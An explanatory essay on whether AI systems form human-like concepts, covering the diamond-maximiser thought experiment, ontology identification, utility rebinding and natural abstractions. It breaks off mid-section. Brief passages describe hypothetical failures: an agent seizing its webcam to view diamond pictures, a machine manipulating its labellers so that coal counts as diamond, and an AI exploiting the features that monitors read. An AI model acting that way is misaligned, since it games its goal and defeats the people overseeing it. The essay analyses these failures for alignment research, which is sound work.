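# Do AI systems learn the same concepts as people? Matching human concepts such as diamond and friendship to an AI's internal concepts

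## What would it mean for an AI to have the same concept as a person?

Most AI systems today are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers using examples until the network's outputs are right. In the process, the network forms internal patterns that respond to things in the world, without anyone programming in what a dog or a diamond is. Some of these patterns look a good deal like human concepts. One hopeful view, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that these patterns match human concepts because the world contains compact summaries that a wide range of learners, including people, will discover and use. The usual test case is diamond, after an old puzzle in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) about how to build a machine that makes as much diamond as possible.

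Researchers use "concept" for two things, which the entry on concepts in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, separates: the mental item that refers to something in the world, and the stored information that a thinker uses to sort things and reason about them. The mental item can refer to the right thing even when much of the stored information is wrong. For example, someone who believes that arthritis affects the muscles is still thinking about arthritis, but will sort patients wrongly. Sorting and reasoning matter most for comparing people with machines, so a concept here is an internal representation that a mind or an AI uses to sort things and draw inferences about them. A concept in this sense doesn't need a name, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, explicitly allows for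 concepts that a machine uses consistently but that no human word describes.

### A diamond passing through a network

An image network receives a photograph of a diamond ring as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. The first layer multiplies those numbers by its weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards, then adds up the results and passes on a new list. The next layer does much the same to that list, and so on until the output. The numbers that the network computes internally are its activations, and they change with every photograph.

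A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that responds to some property of the input. Suppose, unrealistically, that one layer has only three numbers in its list. The ring gives (2, 0, 1) and a lump of coal gives (0, 3, 0.5). Researchers suspect that the direction (0.8, 0, 0.6) corresponds to diamond, so they multiply each list by it, entry by entry, and add the results. The ring scores 2.2 and the coal 0.3. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of numbers and hold even more features, because the directions can overlap a little. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that a single neuron, the unit that produces one number in the list, therefore seldom means much by itself, because it may take part in dozens of features. The idea that features are directions is a working hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues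 list cases where the network stores something in a more complicated shape. Usage of the term also varies, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) counts neurons, directions and parts of larger circuits among the things that researchers call features.

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) proposes two tests for whether part of a network represents a concept. It should become active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or manipulating it should remove or change the concept's effect on the network's predictions. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, does well on both tests. Beckmann and Queloz report that it responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions in several languages, and that it activated most strongly only for that bridge. When researchers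 forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying it was the bridge. The equivalent for diamond would be a feature that responds to diamonds and whose removal stops the system from concluding that a diamond will scratch glass.

Now put the network in a household robot. Its world model is the part of its learned knowledge that predicts how the world is and will be: the ring is in the drawer, and will still be there after the drawer closes. Researchers have not settled on a definition, as *World Models* (2026), a survey, points out; the label covers everything from planning systems to video generators. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a fairly exact test for part of it. Let W be the real jewellery tray, α the camera that turns it into an image, and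 f the layers that turn the image into activations. Let g be a simple readout from the activations to a short description, such as "diamond on the left", and let φ be the description that a person would give of the tray. The network contains a model of the tray if the two routes agree:

φ(W) = g(f(α(W)))

The readout g has to be simple, because a complex one could do the recognising by itself. If an equally simple readout already works on the raw image, the network has not learned the model, since the answer was already easy to read from the data. The test covers only the present state of the world, not the effects of actions.

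An ontology is the set of objects and categories that a world model uses. A jeweller's ontology includes stones, cuts and settings, while a chemist's includes carbon atoms and bonds. In early AI, people wrote ontologies by hand. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, gives the example of medical systems that divided blood vessels into arteries, veins and capillaries. Nobody writes a neural network's ontology by hand, and it may include categories that its users lack. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, imagine someone who believes in a flat Earth and describes every location by its distances from the North Pole and the South Pole. This person expects one distance to shrink as the other grows, but a diver descending into the ocean gets closer to both poles. An AI that tracks depth can account for this,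 but its use of the two distances looks incoherent to the flat-Earther.

### How learning produces concepts that nobody named

In supervised learning, people label each example with the right answer, and training adjusts the network's weights to bring its answers closer to theirs. The network can also learn to detect things the labels don't mention. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, trained a network to recognise kinds of scene and found that it had developed detectors for objects, although the labels named only scenes. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports a similar result for a network trained on 365 scene categories. Among the 512 units of one late layer, it found matches for 51 classes of object and 12 materials. So a network trained only to tell jewellers' shops from bakeries might well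 develop a detector for diamonds. But Freiesleben complains that a well-known 2017 study counted a unit as a match when its active region overlapped the human-marked one by as little as 4%, and that even the best examples it displayed reached only about 30%.

Self-supervised learning needs no labels, because the data supply the answers. Training hides part of the data, typically the next word of a text, and the network has to predict it. Li and colleagues describe a network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and developed a single neuron that closely tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wasn't trained to detect sentiment, but information about the reviewer's mood helps predict what comes next. Beckmann and Queloz note that a network will never learn a distinction that never improves its predictions. If real diamonds and good fakes always led to the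 same words in the training text, the network would not learn to distinguish them.

In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever raised the score. It gets no description of the world, but Li and colleagues cite evidence of map-like representations inside agents that had only learned to navigate and had no built-in map-making component. A mining robot that earns points by the carat would score higher with some representation that separates diamonds from gravel. But while it stays in one mine, the concept "hard lumps from the blue rock" would earn nearly the same points as "crystalline carbon".

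### Agreeing on every familiar diamond

The set of things to which a concept applies is its extension (Otsuka calls it the extent, and contrasts it with the intent, the properties that define membership). People can check only a sample of an extension, and two systems may agree on every item in the sample while sorting by different rules. Suppose a gemmologist and an image classifier agree on ten thousand stones, in which every diamond is clear, cut and polished, and every other stone is dull. If the classifier has been sorting by sparkle, it will misclassify a black, uncut diamond, as well as a clear piece of moissanite, which is silicon carbide and sparkles at least as much as diamond. More testing on the original ten thousand stones would not have revealed the problem.

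There is a mathematical reason to expect this kind of trouble. Given some data and a way of scoring errors, we can define the best possible predictor, but Freiesleben points out that this determines the right output only for inputs that have some probability of appearing in the data. For all other inputs, every output is equally good. The network's output for those inputs depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to favour some patterns over others when the data are consistent with more than one.

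*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network can predict orbits almost perfectly even when its estimates of force don't follow Newton's law. The researchers trained a network on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns, and it predicted positions with a score above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Under Newton's law, force depends on both masses and falls with the square of the distance. From five samples of solar systems, the researchers recovered five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One used the cosine of a cosine of one mass and left out distance.

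Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute this failure to the network's design rather than to neural networks in general. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated starting codes, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it never fully did. With continuous coordinates, and some noise in the training data to stop errors from accumulating, a similar network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When Liu and colleagues also restricted it to the last few positions, it represented forces instead. None of these changes built gravity into the system, which gives some hope that machines will find the concepts physicists use. But the ellipse network also predicted orbits well. Whether a network learned Kepler's concepts or Newton's depended on how many past positions it could use, and no one could have told which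 it had learned from its success on familiar orbits.

### Four questions that debates run together

"Does the AI have our concept of diamond?" can mean at least four things.

1. Does the AI have a counterpart of the human concept?
2. Can people find it?
3. Does it keep the same boundary in new cases and under optimisation pressure, that is, when some system searches hard for whatever scores highest?
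4. Does the AI pursue it as a goal?

A yes to any one of these is compatible with a no to the next.

Even if a network has a counterpart of diamond, researchers looking for it can find a different concept. Suppose they collect photographs with and without diamonds and compute the direction in the network's activations that best separates the two groups. If every diamond in the photographs is set in an engagement ring, that direction may well represent engagement rings. Freiesleben makes the same point with basketballs, which might be the only orange things in a set of pictures.

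Suppose researchers find a feature that responds to diamonds in all their test photographs, and the network's inferences about diamonds go wrong when they suppress it. If they then search for the image that produces the strongest response, that image might not contain a diamond. Freiesleben describes a classifier that labeled a panda a gibbon after researchers added noise too faint for people to see, and a small printed patch that made classifiers label whatever was beside it a toaster. Similarly, a feature can sort ordinary photographs very well and still respond most strongly to a pattern with no diamond in it. Even without an attacker, any AI that is scored by such a feature has an incentive to find those patterns.

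Finally, an AI could draw the boundary correctly in every case, including cases designed to fool it, and still not want diamonds. A geologist can know exactly what counts as diamond without wanting to own any. A sorting machine at a mine could use a flawless concept of diamond only to increase revenue, and stop using it if gravel became more profitable. A capable AI's world model will include categories, such as rust and traffic, for things the AI presumably won't pursue.

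An AI could also pursue diamond using a concept that nobody has located. So evidence that AI systems form a diamond-like concept is only weak evidence that people can find that concept inside the systems, and even weaker evidence about what the systems will try to do.

### Why the question came up in AI alignment

Someone who tells an AI to keep the diamond safe relies on "diamond" meaning the same thing to both of them. If it doesn't, they may not notice for a while, because, as *Alignment Games* (2026) notes of people working with AI systems, differences between concepts can stay hidden beneath shared language. Inspecting the AI's activations has the same weakness, since a monitor that reads "diamond present" from them is only as reliable as the match between the feature it reads and the actual diamond. A developer who wants diamond to be the AI's goal also needs the AI to have an internal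 concept that the goal can refer to.

In *Concept Alignment*, an early general paper on the problem, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argued that people and AI systems have to align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values. They give the example of a young child who thinks that the amount of juice increases when it is poured into a taller glass. An adult and that child will struggle to agree on a fair share, however much they both care about fairness. They also describe an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. In a puzzle they borrow from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, a speaker of an unknown language points towards a rabbit and says "gavagai". The word could mean rabbit, undetached rabbit part, or a brief stage in the life of a rabbit, and nothing in the speaker's behaviour settles which. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's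 fluent use of the word "diamond" can't establish what its concept of diamond is. They doubted that the usual way of correcting chatbots, which trains them on people's rankings of their answers, helps much with this. That method works on behaviour, and in early 2024 they saw no way of telling whether it made the underlying concepts any more human.

An earlier, more formal version of this argument appears in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), which studies programs that infer what people want from what they do. In its example, Alice wants a coffee from a bakery in a closed courtyard. The only way in is through a building that she doesn't realise is unlocked, so she goes to a fast-food place instead. A standard program estimates her preferences from her route and assumes that she plans with the true map, so it infers that she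 likes fast food. The alternative program estimates both her preferences and the map as she conceives it. In simulated mazes built on this pattern, the standard program inferred the wrong preferences with high confidence for walkers like Alice, while the alternative inferred the right ones, even though the walker reached the preferred goal in only one of three demonstrations. A hundred human participants who were shown the same routes reasoned much more like the alternative program.

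That is decent evidence that ignoring someone's concepts leads to mistakes about their values, at least in small mazes. It fits less well with the idea that concepts have to be worked out before values. The program that worked inferred Alice's concepts and preferences together from the same few walks, and each guess constrained the other.

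## Why is diamond the test case, and how clear is the concept?

Diamond became the standard example because it has so little to do with human values. Yudkowsky (2015), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked in *Diamond maximizer* how to write a program that would create about as much diamond as physically possible, given a computer of any size. He picked diamond because people can say exactly what it is in terms of carbon atoms, without first settling a question such as what happiness is. If the problem is still very hard, the complexity of human values can't be the only thing that makes alignment difficult.

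By his definition, a carbon atom counts as diamond while it is covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, meaning that it shares electrons with them. An atom is carbon if its nucleus has six protons, however many neutrons it has. The program's utility function scores each possible future by adding up the time that all carbon atoms spend as diamond. One atom that stays in a diamond for ten years therefore adds as much to the score as ten atoms that stay for one year.

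The first version of the page defined diamond as carbon atoms bound to three other carbon atoms instead of four, until a reader, Malcolm Ocean, asked whether that was right. The mistake was serious because each carbon atom in graphite has exactly three carbon neighbours. A machine that followed the first version would have filled the universe with graphite and counted almost none of a real diamond as diamond.

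Yudkowsky also described a simplified version, in which the computer is safely outside the world it acts on and never meets another agent like itself. By his account, the remaining problem is probably ontology identification, which means finding what a goal refers to inside a world model whose categories are unknown or changing. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented that diamond was a good example to have at hand, but doubted that it was much easier than the real problem.

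### What the definition counts as diamond

Counting a carbon atom as diamond whenever it has four carbon neighbours gives odd results for neopentane, adamantane and other substances. Neopentane is a hydrocarbon that boils at about 10 °C, so it is a gas in a warm room. Its molecule has one carbon atom bonded to four others, so a fifth of its carbon counts as diamond. Adamantane has ten carbon atoms in the same cage that repeats throughout a diamond crystal, with hydrogen atoms capping the outside. None of its carbon counts as diamond, because four of the atoms have three carbon neighbours and the other six have two.

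| Substance | Carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond, below the surface | 100% | The usual cubic crystal |
| Hexagonal diamond (lonsdaleite) | 100% | The same bonds, with the layers stacked in a different order |
| Tetrahedral amorphous carbon | Up to almost 90% | A hard coating with no crystal structure |
| Butyl rubber | About 25% | The material of many inner tubes |
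| Neopentane | 20% | A gas in a warm room |
| Cholesterol | 7% (2 of 27) | A fatty substance in every human body |
| Triamantane | 6% (1 of 18) | Three diamond cages joined together |
| Adamantane | 0% | A single diamond cage |
| Graphite | 0% | Flat sheets in which each atom has three neighbours |

The lower rows do little harm, though they look embarrassing. Yudkowsky allowed any precise definition, as long as only things people would see as diamond get the highest score. A machine built to get a high score has no reason to turn carbon into rubber when the same carbon would score four times as much if made into diamond.

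Hexagonal diamond, or lonsdaleite, is more of a worry because it scores as high as ordinary diamond, though mineralogists count it as a separate mineral. If lonsdaleite were slightly easier to make, the machine would fill the universe with it instead. That might bother a jeweller, though hardly someone who wanted diamond as an abrasive.

An extra clause could require the cubic crystal, but it would have to specify how large the crystal must be and how many flaws it may have. Natural diamonds often contain nitrogen, and under the present definition a single nitrogen atom in place of a carbon atom lowers the score by five points, one for the missing carbon atom and one for each of its four neighbours, which now have only three carbon neighbours each. The definition gives a definite number for any arrangement of atoms. The everyday concept of diamond is looser, and people who use it have never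 had to agree about most of these cases.

### Where would a program look for diamonds?

Even a perfect definition of diamond would leave two gaps, according to *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, a reference site Yudkowsky founded. One is the unknown substrate, meaning that people may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. Carbon nuclei contain protons, protons contain quarks, and quarks may be made of something more basic. The other is the unknown representation, where people may know exactly what diamonds are but not where they appear in the machine's model of the world.

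To show the second gap, Arbital starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI receives inputs, such as webcam pixels, and a reward signal. It considers every computer program that could predict both from AIXI's actions, favours simple programs that have predicted well so far, and takes the action it expects to bring the most reward. AIXI-tl is a finite variant that considers only programs that are shorter than *l* bits and finish within time *t*.

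Suppose the designers of AIXI-tl want it to maximise diamonds instead of reward. Its best program may predict the webcam images perfectly, and may even model the room in atomic detail. But the designers understand the format of only the final output, the predicted pixels and reward. They have no general rule for working out the number of diamonds from the program's other bits. In Arbital's most extreme example, the program makes its predictions by simulating a whole universe, where a civilisation evolves and starts predicting webcam images. To count diamonds, the designers would have to find that civilisation in the bits and decode its thoughts, and this would work only if the civilisation had kept count of the diamonds outside the simulation.

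The designers could ask for pictures of diamonds instead, since those do appear in the input. AIXI would then arrange to see pictures of diamonds, for example by having something seize control of its webcam. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*, had already considered goals of this kind. One advantage is that the format of the input stays the same however much the agent's model of physics changes. But the input is only a proxy for the state of the world, and the agent may find it easier to manipulate the input than the world.

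### A goal written in the wrong physics

In the next thought experiment, the designers of an agent know how it represents the world because they fix the format themselves. They live in about 1900 and know about atoms but nothing smaller. They require every hypothesis of their agent, AIXI-atomic, to be a universe of classical atoms. Carbon atoms have the code 6, and each atom comes with a list of the atoms it is bonded to. A line of code can then measure the amount of diamond by counting the carbon atoms that are bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms.

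To make the designers' task easier, the story assumes that their physics fits everything they have observed so far, if necessary with ad hoc patches, and that they have a rule for turning simulated light into webcam pixels. AIXI-atomic can then calculate how much diamond to expect from each action, averaged over all the universes it considers possible, and choose the action with the highest expected amount.

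Then experiments reveal atomic nuclei and quantum effects. A person would conclude that carbon atoms have parts, but none of AIXI-atomic's hypotheses allows that. The simplest explanation it can give is that an enormous computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the webcam. AIXI-atomic then tries to make diamond in the universe that supposedly surrounds this computer. Arbital concedes that AIXI-atomic's behaviour would be hard to predict, but it probably wouldn't make diamonds in our universe.

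Adding quantum universes to the list of hypotheses would not be enough to fix this. If the line of code finds no 6s in a quantum universe, every action there scores zero. The agent then chooses its actions based only on the few improbable universes with indivisible carbon, just as it would if it had never considered quantum universes.

A real machine would use what Arbital calls a multi-level map instead of modeling everything in atoms. It would think about aircraft in terms of wings, chemistry in terms of atoms and nuclear engineering in terms of nuclei. The problem could then arise sooner, because the machine may well find a way to represent diamonds with less computation long before it discovers new physics, and a goal that refers to the old representation will fail in the same way. But the levels might also help. If the goal refers to diamond at the level of stones and rings, the machine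 can revise its nuclear physics without affecting the goal. According to Arbital, there was no known mathematical theory of reasoning with such maps, even for a machine with unlimited computing power.

### Carrying a goal across a change of categories

AIXI-atomic's designers wanted it to learn that a carbon atom is a nucleus of six protons with electrons around it, and to keep counting carbon atoms, which seems like common sense. Learning that atoms have nuclei is an example of an ontological shift, a change in an agent's basic categories. Reinterpreting the goal to fit the new categories is called utility rebinding.

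Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* offers a default rule for people in this position. If X turns out to consist of Y, they should value Y as they valued X. Someone who loved warmth, for example, can value the disordered motion of particles after learning that heat consists of it. That seems right, but it doesn't explain how a machine could find Y in its new world model.

Arbital's claim that no candidate formula exists is a little unfair to de Blanc, who had tried one on a very small example. In it, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares.

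The method looks for a translation from each new square to the old ones, and another back. To check the pair, it translates a new square into the old model, makes a move there and translates the result back. The result should match making the same move directly in the new model. The check also runs in the opposite direction, and what the agent would see should match too. A simple search adjusts the translations to make the total mismatch as small as possible.

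The best of ten runs matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It matched the new middle square about half with the old second square and half with the old third. The agent's goal therefore carried over as people would expect, with a score of 1 for the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else.

The right-hand end was an easy target, though, since the agent can see when it gets there. If the goal had been to stand on the second square, the same translation would give 1 to the new second square and about 0.5 to the middle one. The 0.5 is a by-product of fitting one model to the other, not a judgment that the middle square is half as good. The method works only for models with a finite list of states and is too slow for large ones, and de Blanc described it as ad hoc.

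Carbon-14 poses a similar problem for a diamond maximiser. It has six protons, like ordinary carbon, but eight neutrons instead of six. It forms the same bonds, weighs more, and slowly decays into nitrogen. An agent that learned about carbon before anyone knew about neutrons would have no instructions on whether carbon-14 counts. Yudkowsky's definition includes it by allowing any number of neutrons, but he could write that only because he already knew about neutrons.

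A stricter reading might count an atom only if it and its four neighbours were all carbon-12. A natural diamond would then lose about 5% of its score, because about 1.1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has seven neutrons.

The physical facts don't determine which reading is right, because each reading describes the atoms accurately. Arbital compares the choice to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Even if scientists agreed on every fact about a chimpanzee's brain, people would still have to decide how much to care about an animal with some parts of a human mind but not others. On this view, anyone who designs a rule for rebinding a goal makes some decisions about values, whether or not they notice.

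Jade turned out to be two minerals. Chinese carvers worked one green stone, nephrite, for thousands of years, and in the eighteenth century large amounts of a similar stone began to arrive from Burma. In 1863 the French mineralogist Alexis Damour showed that the Burmese stone was a different mineral, now called jadeite. Nephrite is a silicate of calcium and magnesium, while jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium. The trade kept the name jade for both, but it could have reserved the name for nephrite without contradicting the chemistry.

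The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a word like "water" refers to whatever shares the hidden structure of the samples people point to. He used jade as a case where the samples have two hidden structures. Arbital gives an invented example of a similar case, in which people who value warmth discover that they have been grouping the heat of a fire with the heat of chilli peppers. By default they would keep valuing both kinds, but the discovery might give them a reason to care about only one. A machine told to collect jade would need some way to determine whether its owners would want both kinds or only one.

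*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) argues that ontology identification is several problems that need different solutions. In some, the model describes the same surroundings in finer detail, as when subatomic physics replaces atomic physics, while in others the context changes but the level of detail stays the same. Laboratory-grown diamonds seem to be a change of context. Their atoms are arranged just like those of mined diamonds, yet some buyers don't regard them as real diamonds, and knowing more physics wouldn't help a machine predict that.

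### Pointing at diamonds instead of describing them

AIXI's hypotheses were unreadable because they could be any program. Arbital therefore suggests a restricted language for hypotheses, in which every model of the world consists of objects, categories and causes. Programmers could then write a routine that searches the current model for diamond, and run it again whenever the model changes.

The routine might search by description, looking for things bonded to four similar things, but this would also match silicon, which has the same crystal structure as diamond. Arbital's more detailed description requires each atom to contain six of each of three smaller things, presumably electrons, protons and neutrons. This excludes silicon, but it also excludes carbon-13, which brings back the stricter reading that lowers a natural diamond's score by 5%.

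Alternatively, people could show the machine labelled pictures, and the routine could search the machine's model for whatever caused the ones labelled "diamond". Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, explains why looking for the cause is necessary, using the example of an AI that is supposed to cure cancer. Its programmers show it healthy patients, which it receives as a pattern of pixels, but they want its goal to be about the patients.

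Labeled pictures are an ambiguous way to teach a machine what a diamond is, because each picture has many causes. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* traces the label on a picture of a strawberry back through the person who classified it, the person who put the strawberry on a pedestal, the strawberry and the farm that grew it. A picture of a diamond depends on the light, the stone, whoever placed it there and the pressure deep in the Earth that formed it. All of these can be present every time the label is "diamond". More varied pictures would rule some of them out. Including laboratory-grown stones would exclude the pressure inside the Earth, and using photographs from several studios would exclude a particular lamp. But a person labels every example, so a machine could conclude that its goal is to make people say "diamond".

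A more exotic worry, which Arbital credits to Christiano, is that a very advanced AI might come to believe that a distant superintelligence is simulating it. That superintelligence's choices would then determine the most probable cause of the AI's pictures, and therefore the AI's goal.

If the routine finds several candidates, the machine could reasonably ask its programmers which one they meant. But to do that it needs a concept of its programmers, which can fail in the same way. An agent told that programmers consist of carbon atoms may find only quantum fields in its new physics.

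Some of this can be studied on a much smaller scale. Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The rules describe only cells, but people can easily recognise a glider, a small pattern that moves diagonally across the grid. The task is to identify gliders inside a model of the cells, and the Alignment Research Center expects the same approach to apply to finding "strawberry" in a model of quantum field theory.

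### Could the machine just learn the concept again?

A commenter on Arbital's page objected that the difficulty comes entirely from writing the goal by hand. If the machine learned what a programmer is from experience, it can use the same method to learn what a programmer is under the new physics. It probably wouldn't even need to relearn this, since its beliefs about programmers would adjust along with its other beliefs. Six months later the commenter still considered the objection serious and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently responded in the same way. On this view, diamond is a misleading example because it is so easy to define. People are tempted to specify a model of the world and mark the diamonds in it, which everyone agrees would be hopeless for real human goals.

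AIXI-atomic failed because its designers had forbidden it to learn that atoms have parts. Nobody builds AI systems that way now, and letting a neural network learn its categories from data is a good answer to the problem. People could still recognise diamonds easily enough after physicists discovered the atomic nucleus in 1911. A developer could therefore train the goal along with the concept, without defining diamond, as Alex Turner later proposed.

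The objection is weaker when the old examples leave the answer open. Someone who learned "jade" from nephrite alone could relearn it after 1863 to include or exclude jadeite, and either version would fit every stone they had ever handled. A machine that relearns its concepts will also end up with one version or the other, depending on its inductive bias, and it might never detect that there was a choice to ask about.

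Relearning also gives the machine a new way to cheat. If its goal is whatever the learning method produces next time, it can raise its score by influencing what it is taught, for instance by getting someone to label coal as diamond. Arbital says a solution would have to rule this out, and suggests that the machine should treat the boundaries of its goal as a fact about the past, which its future actions can't change. But this is hard to combine with relearning, which is useful only because it can redraw those boundaries when the machine's understanding of physics changes.

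The commenter accepted that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, and objected only that diamond maximisation was a strange way to approach it. This objection leaves the problem of the unknown representation largely unresolved. A machine may relearn the concept of diamond easily, but its developers may still be unable to find the concept or tell whether the machine's goal now refers to the relearned version.

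Relearning also assumes that the new world model contains a concept close to diamond. Arbital presents this as a hope that the best explanation of the machine's data would already include diamond as a natural category, say number 803,844 on a long list, so the programmers would only have to find it. The page gives no argument that a machine's list would include diamond.

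## Why might very different learners arrive at the same physical concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect diamond to be among a machine's concepts. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, laid it out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He started from the observation that most details of a thing make no predictable difference to anything far away. A metal gear contains a huge number of jiggling atoms, but its angle is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. In a box of perfectly bouncy balls, chaos magnifies the slightest uncertainty until nobody can predict where any ball will be. But the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, and physicists use these quantities to describe a gas. Wentworth calls compact summaries like these abstractions.

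A one-carat diamond contains about 10²² carbon atoms, but its weight, shape and position, plus a few facts about the material, are enough to predict whether it will scratch a window or roll off a table. A person or an AI that has to predict such things would save a lot of effort by keeping track of those few properties instead of the individual atoms, so both might end up tracking the same ones.

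Wentworth split the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, everything that matters at a distance fits in a summary far smaller than the system. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learners find and use roughly the same summaries. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

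Abstractability and human-compatibility are empirical claims. Wentworth proposed testing them by simulating a realistic system in fine detail, calculating what information reaches distant parts of the simulation, and checking whether that information is compact and whether people recognise it. Convergence is a more mathematical claim, since there ought to be theorems about which learners find which summaries. In 2021 he didn't know what those theorems should say, and he expected to find out partly by training various learners in simulated worlds.

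Abstractability is the easiest of these to believe. The speed of a sled could in principle depend on billions of things, including the phase of the moon, but controlling about a dozen of them gives the same speed every time. A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* pointed out that this only shows useful summaries exist. It doesn't show that there is a single best set of them, which would make an AI's concepts match ours.

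In a reply to another comment, Wentworth argued that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, meaning there are gaps between them. Islanders near the equator may have no concept of snow, but two people who do have one won't have slightly different concepts of it. This would explain how people learn a new word from a few examples, even though those examples fit many possible meanings, as in Quine's "gavagai" puzzle. It would also help concepts survive new discoveries. When people first saw the cells in wood under a microscope, they did not decide that what they had called trees were really "cell-trees".

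### A theorem about two models of the same world

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, one agent's concept is sure to have a counterpart in another's. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a model of the same surroundings, and both can observe two parts of those surroundings, X₁ and X₂. Each model has a latent, a variable that explains the observations but isn't itself observed, such as the temperature of a gas. A latent Λ (lambda) is natural if it meets two conditions.

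Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂

Under mediation, someone who knows Λ can't predict X₂ any better by looking at X₁, because Λ accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Under redundancy, either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

The theorem has two main assumptions. Alice and Bob must give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, and both of their latents must satisfy mediation. Their models can disagree about everything else. If Alice's latent Λ_A is also redundant, and therefore natural, then Bob's latent Λ_B determines it:

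H(Λ_A | Λ_B) = 0

Here H is conditional entropy, the average number of bits of information about Λ_A that someone who knows Λ_B still lacks. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Alice can calculate her latent from X₁ or from X₂, and the two results always agree. Once Bob's latent is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so the two results are independent as well. But two quantities that are independent and always equal can't vary, so fixing Bob's latent also fixes Alice's.

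No other kind of latent comes with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because someone who already knows all of X₁ can learn nothing more about X₂ from it. For Alice's latent to be recoverable from Bob's in that case, it must be a function of X₁ alone. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ alone too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

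Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's, but the reverse may not hold, because Bob's may contain a great deal that Alice's lacks. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and they differ only in how they label the same information.

Exact cases are rare in practice, so the approximate version matters more. Suppose Bob's latent satisfies mediation with an error of at most ε_med bits, and each part of the world leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent. Then:

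H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Small failures of the conditions therefore lead to only small failures of translation.

### A loaded die, rolled a thousand times

Half the dice in a bag are fair, and the other half are loaded so that six comes up half the time. Someone draws one die and rolls it 1,000 times. In both the first 500 rolls and the last 500, a fair die gives about 83 sixes and a loaded one about 250, typically give or take about ten, which makes them almost impossible to confuse. Whether the die is loaded is very nearly a natural latent, because either half of the rolls is enough to work it out, and once it is known, the first half doesn't help predict the second.

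Suppose Alice's latent is "loaded or fair", while Bob has never heard of loaded dice and just keeps a list of the first 500 rolls. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, as the theorem requires, because counting the sixes on his list shows whether the die is loaded. But Bob may never have counted them, so he may lack Alice's concept even though his model contains the information in it.

Redundancy would fail badly if X₁ and X₂ were single rolls, because someone who had seen one roll would still lack 0.91 of the 1 bit needed to tell whether the die is loaded. Wentworth and Lorell advise against treating all 1,000 rolls as separate parts, because the error bound they proved grows with the number of parts. Two large batches usually give a much better bound.

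Their worked example is a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair, where the more common side may differ between batches. The flips are independent once the coin's bias is known, so ε_med is zero. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's result. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose but still informative.

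### What a diamond's parts have in common

Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is a gas that has settled in a container. Any small region is enough to estimate the temperature, and given the temperature, the molecules in one region barely help predict those in a distant one. Temperature is therefore an approximate natural latent.

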